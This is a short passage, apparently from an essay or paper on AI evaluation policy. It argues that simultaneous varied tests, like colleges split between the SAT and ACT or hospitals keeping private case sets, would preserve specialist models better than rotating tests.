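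Rotating tests would imitate a changing environment most closely but may do the least to keep a variety of models in use. If every buyer moves from a coding test to a legal one on the same day, developers who know the rotation have reason to train one model for both. The artificial selection experiments suggest that using different tests at the same time would protect specialists better. Hedden and Raghavan describe a similar choice in American college admissions, where applicants can take either the SAT or the ACT. If half of the colleges accept only the SAT and half only the ACT, a student can prepare for one exam and compete for places at the colleges that accept it, whereas all students compete in a single pool if every college accepts both. Hospitals could likewise each keep a private set of test cases from their own patients, although a small hospital might not have enough cases to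 tell two good models apart.
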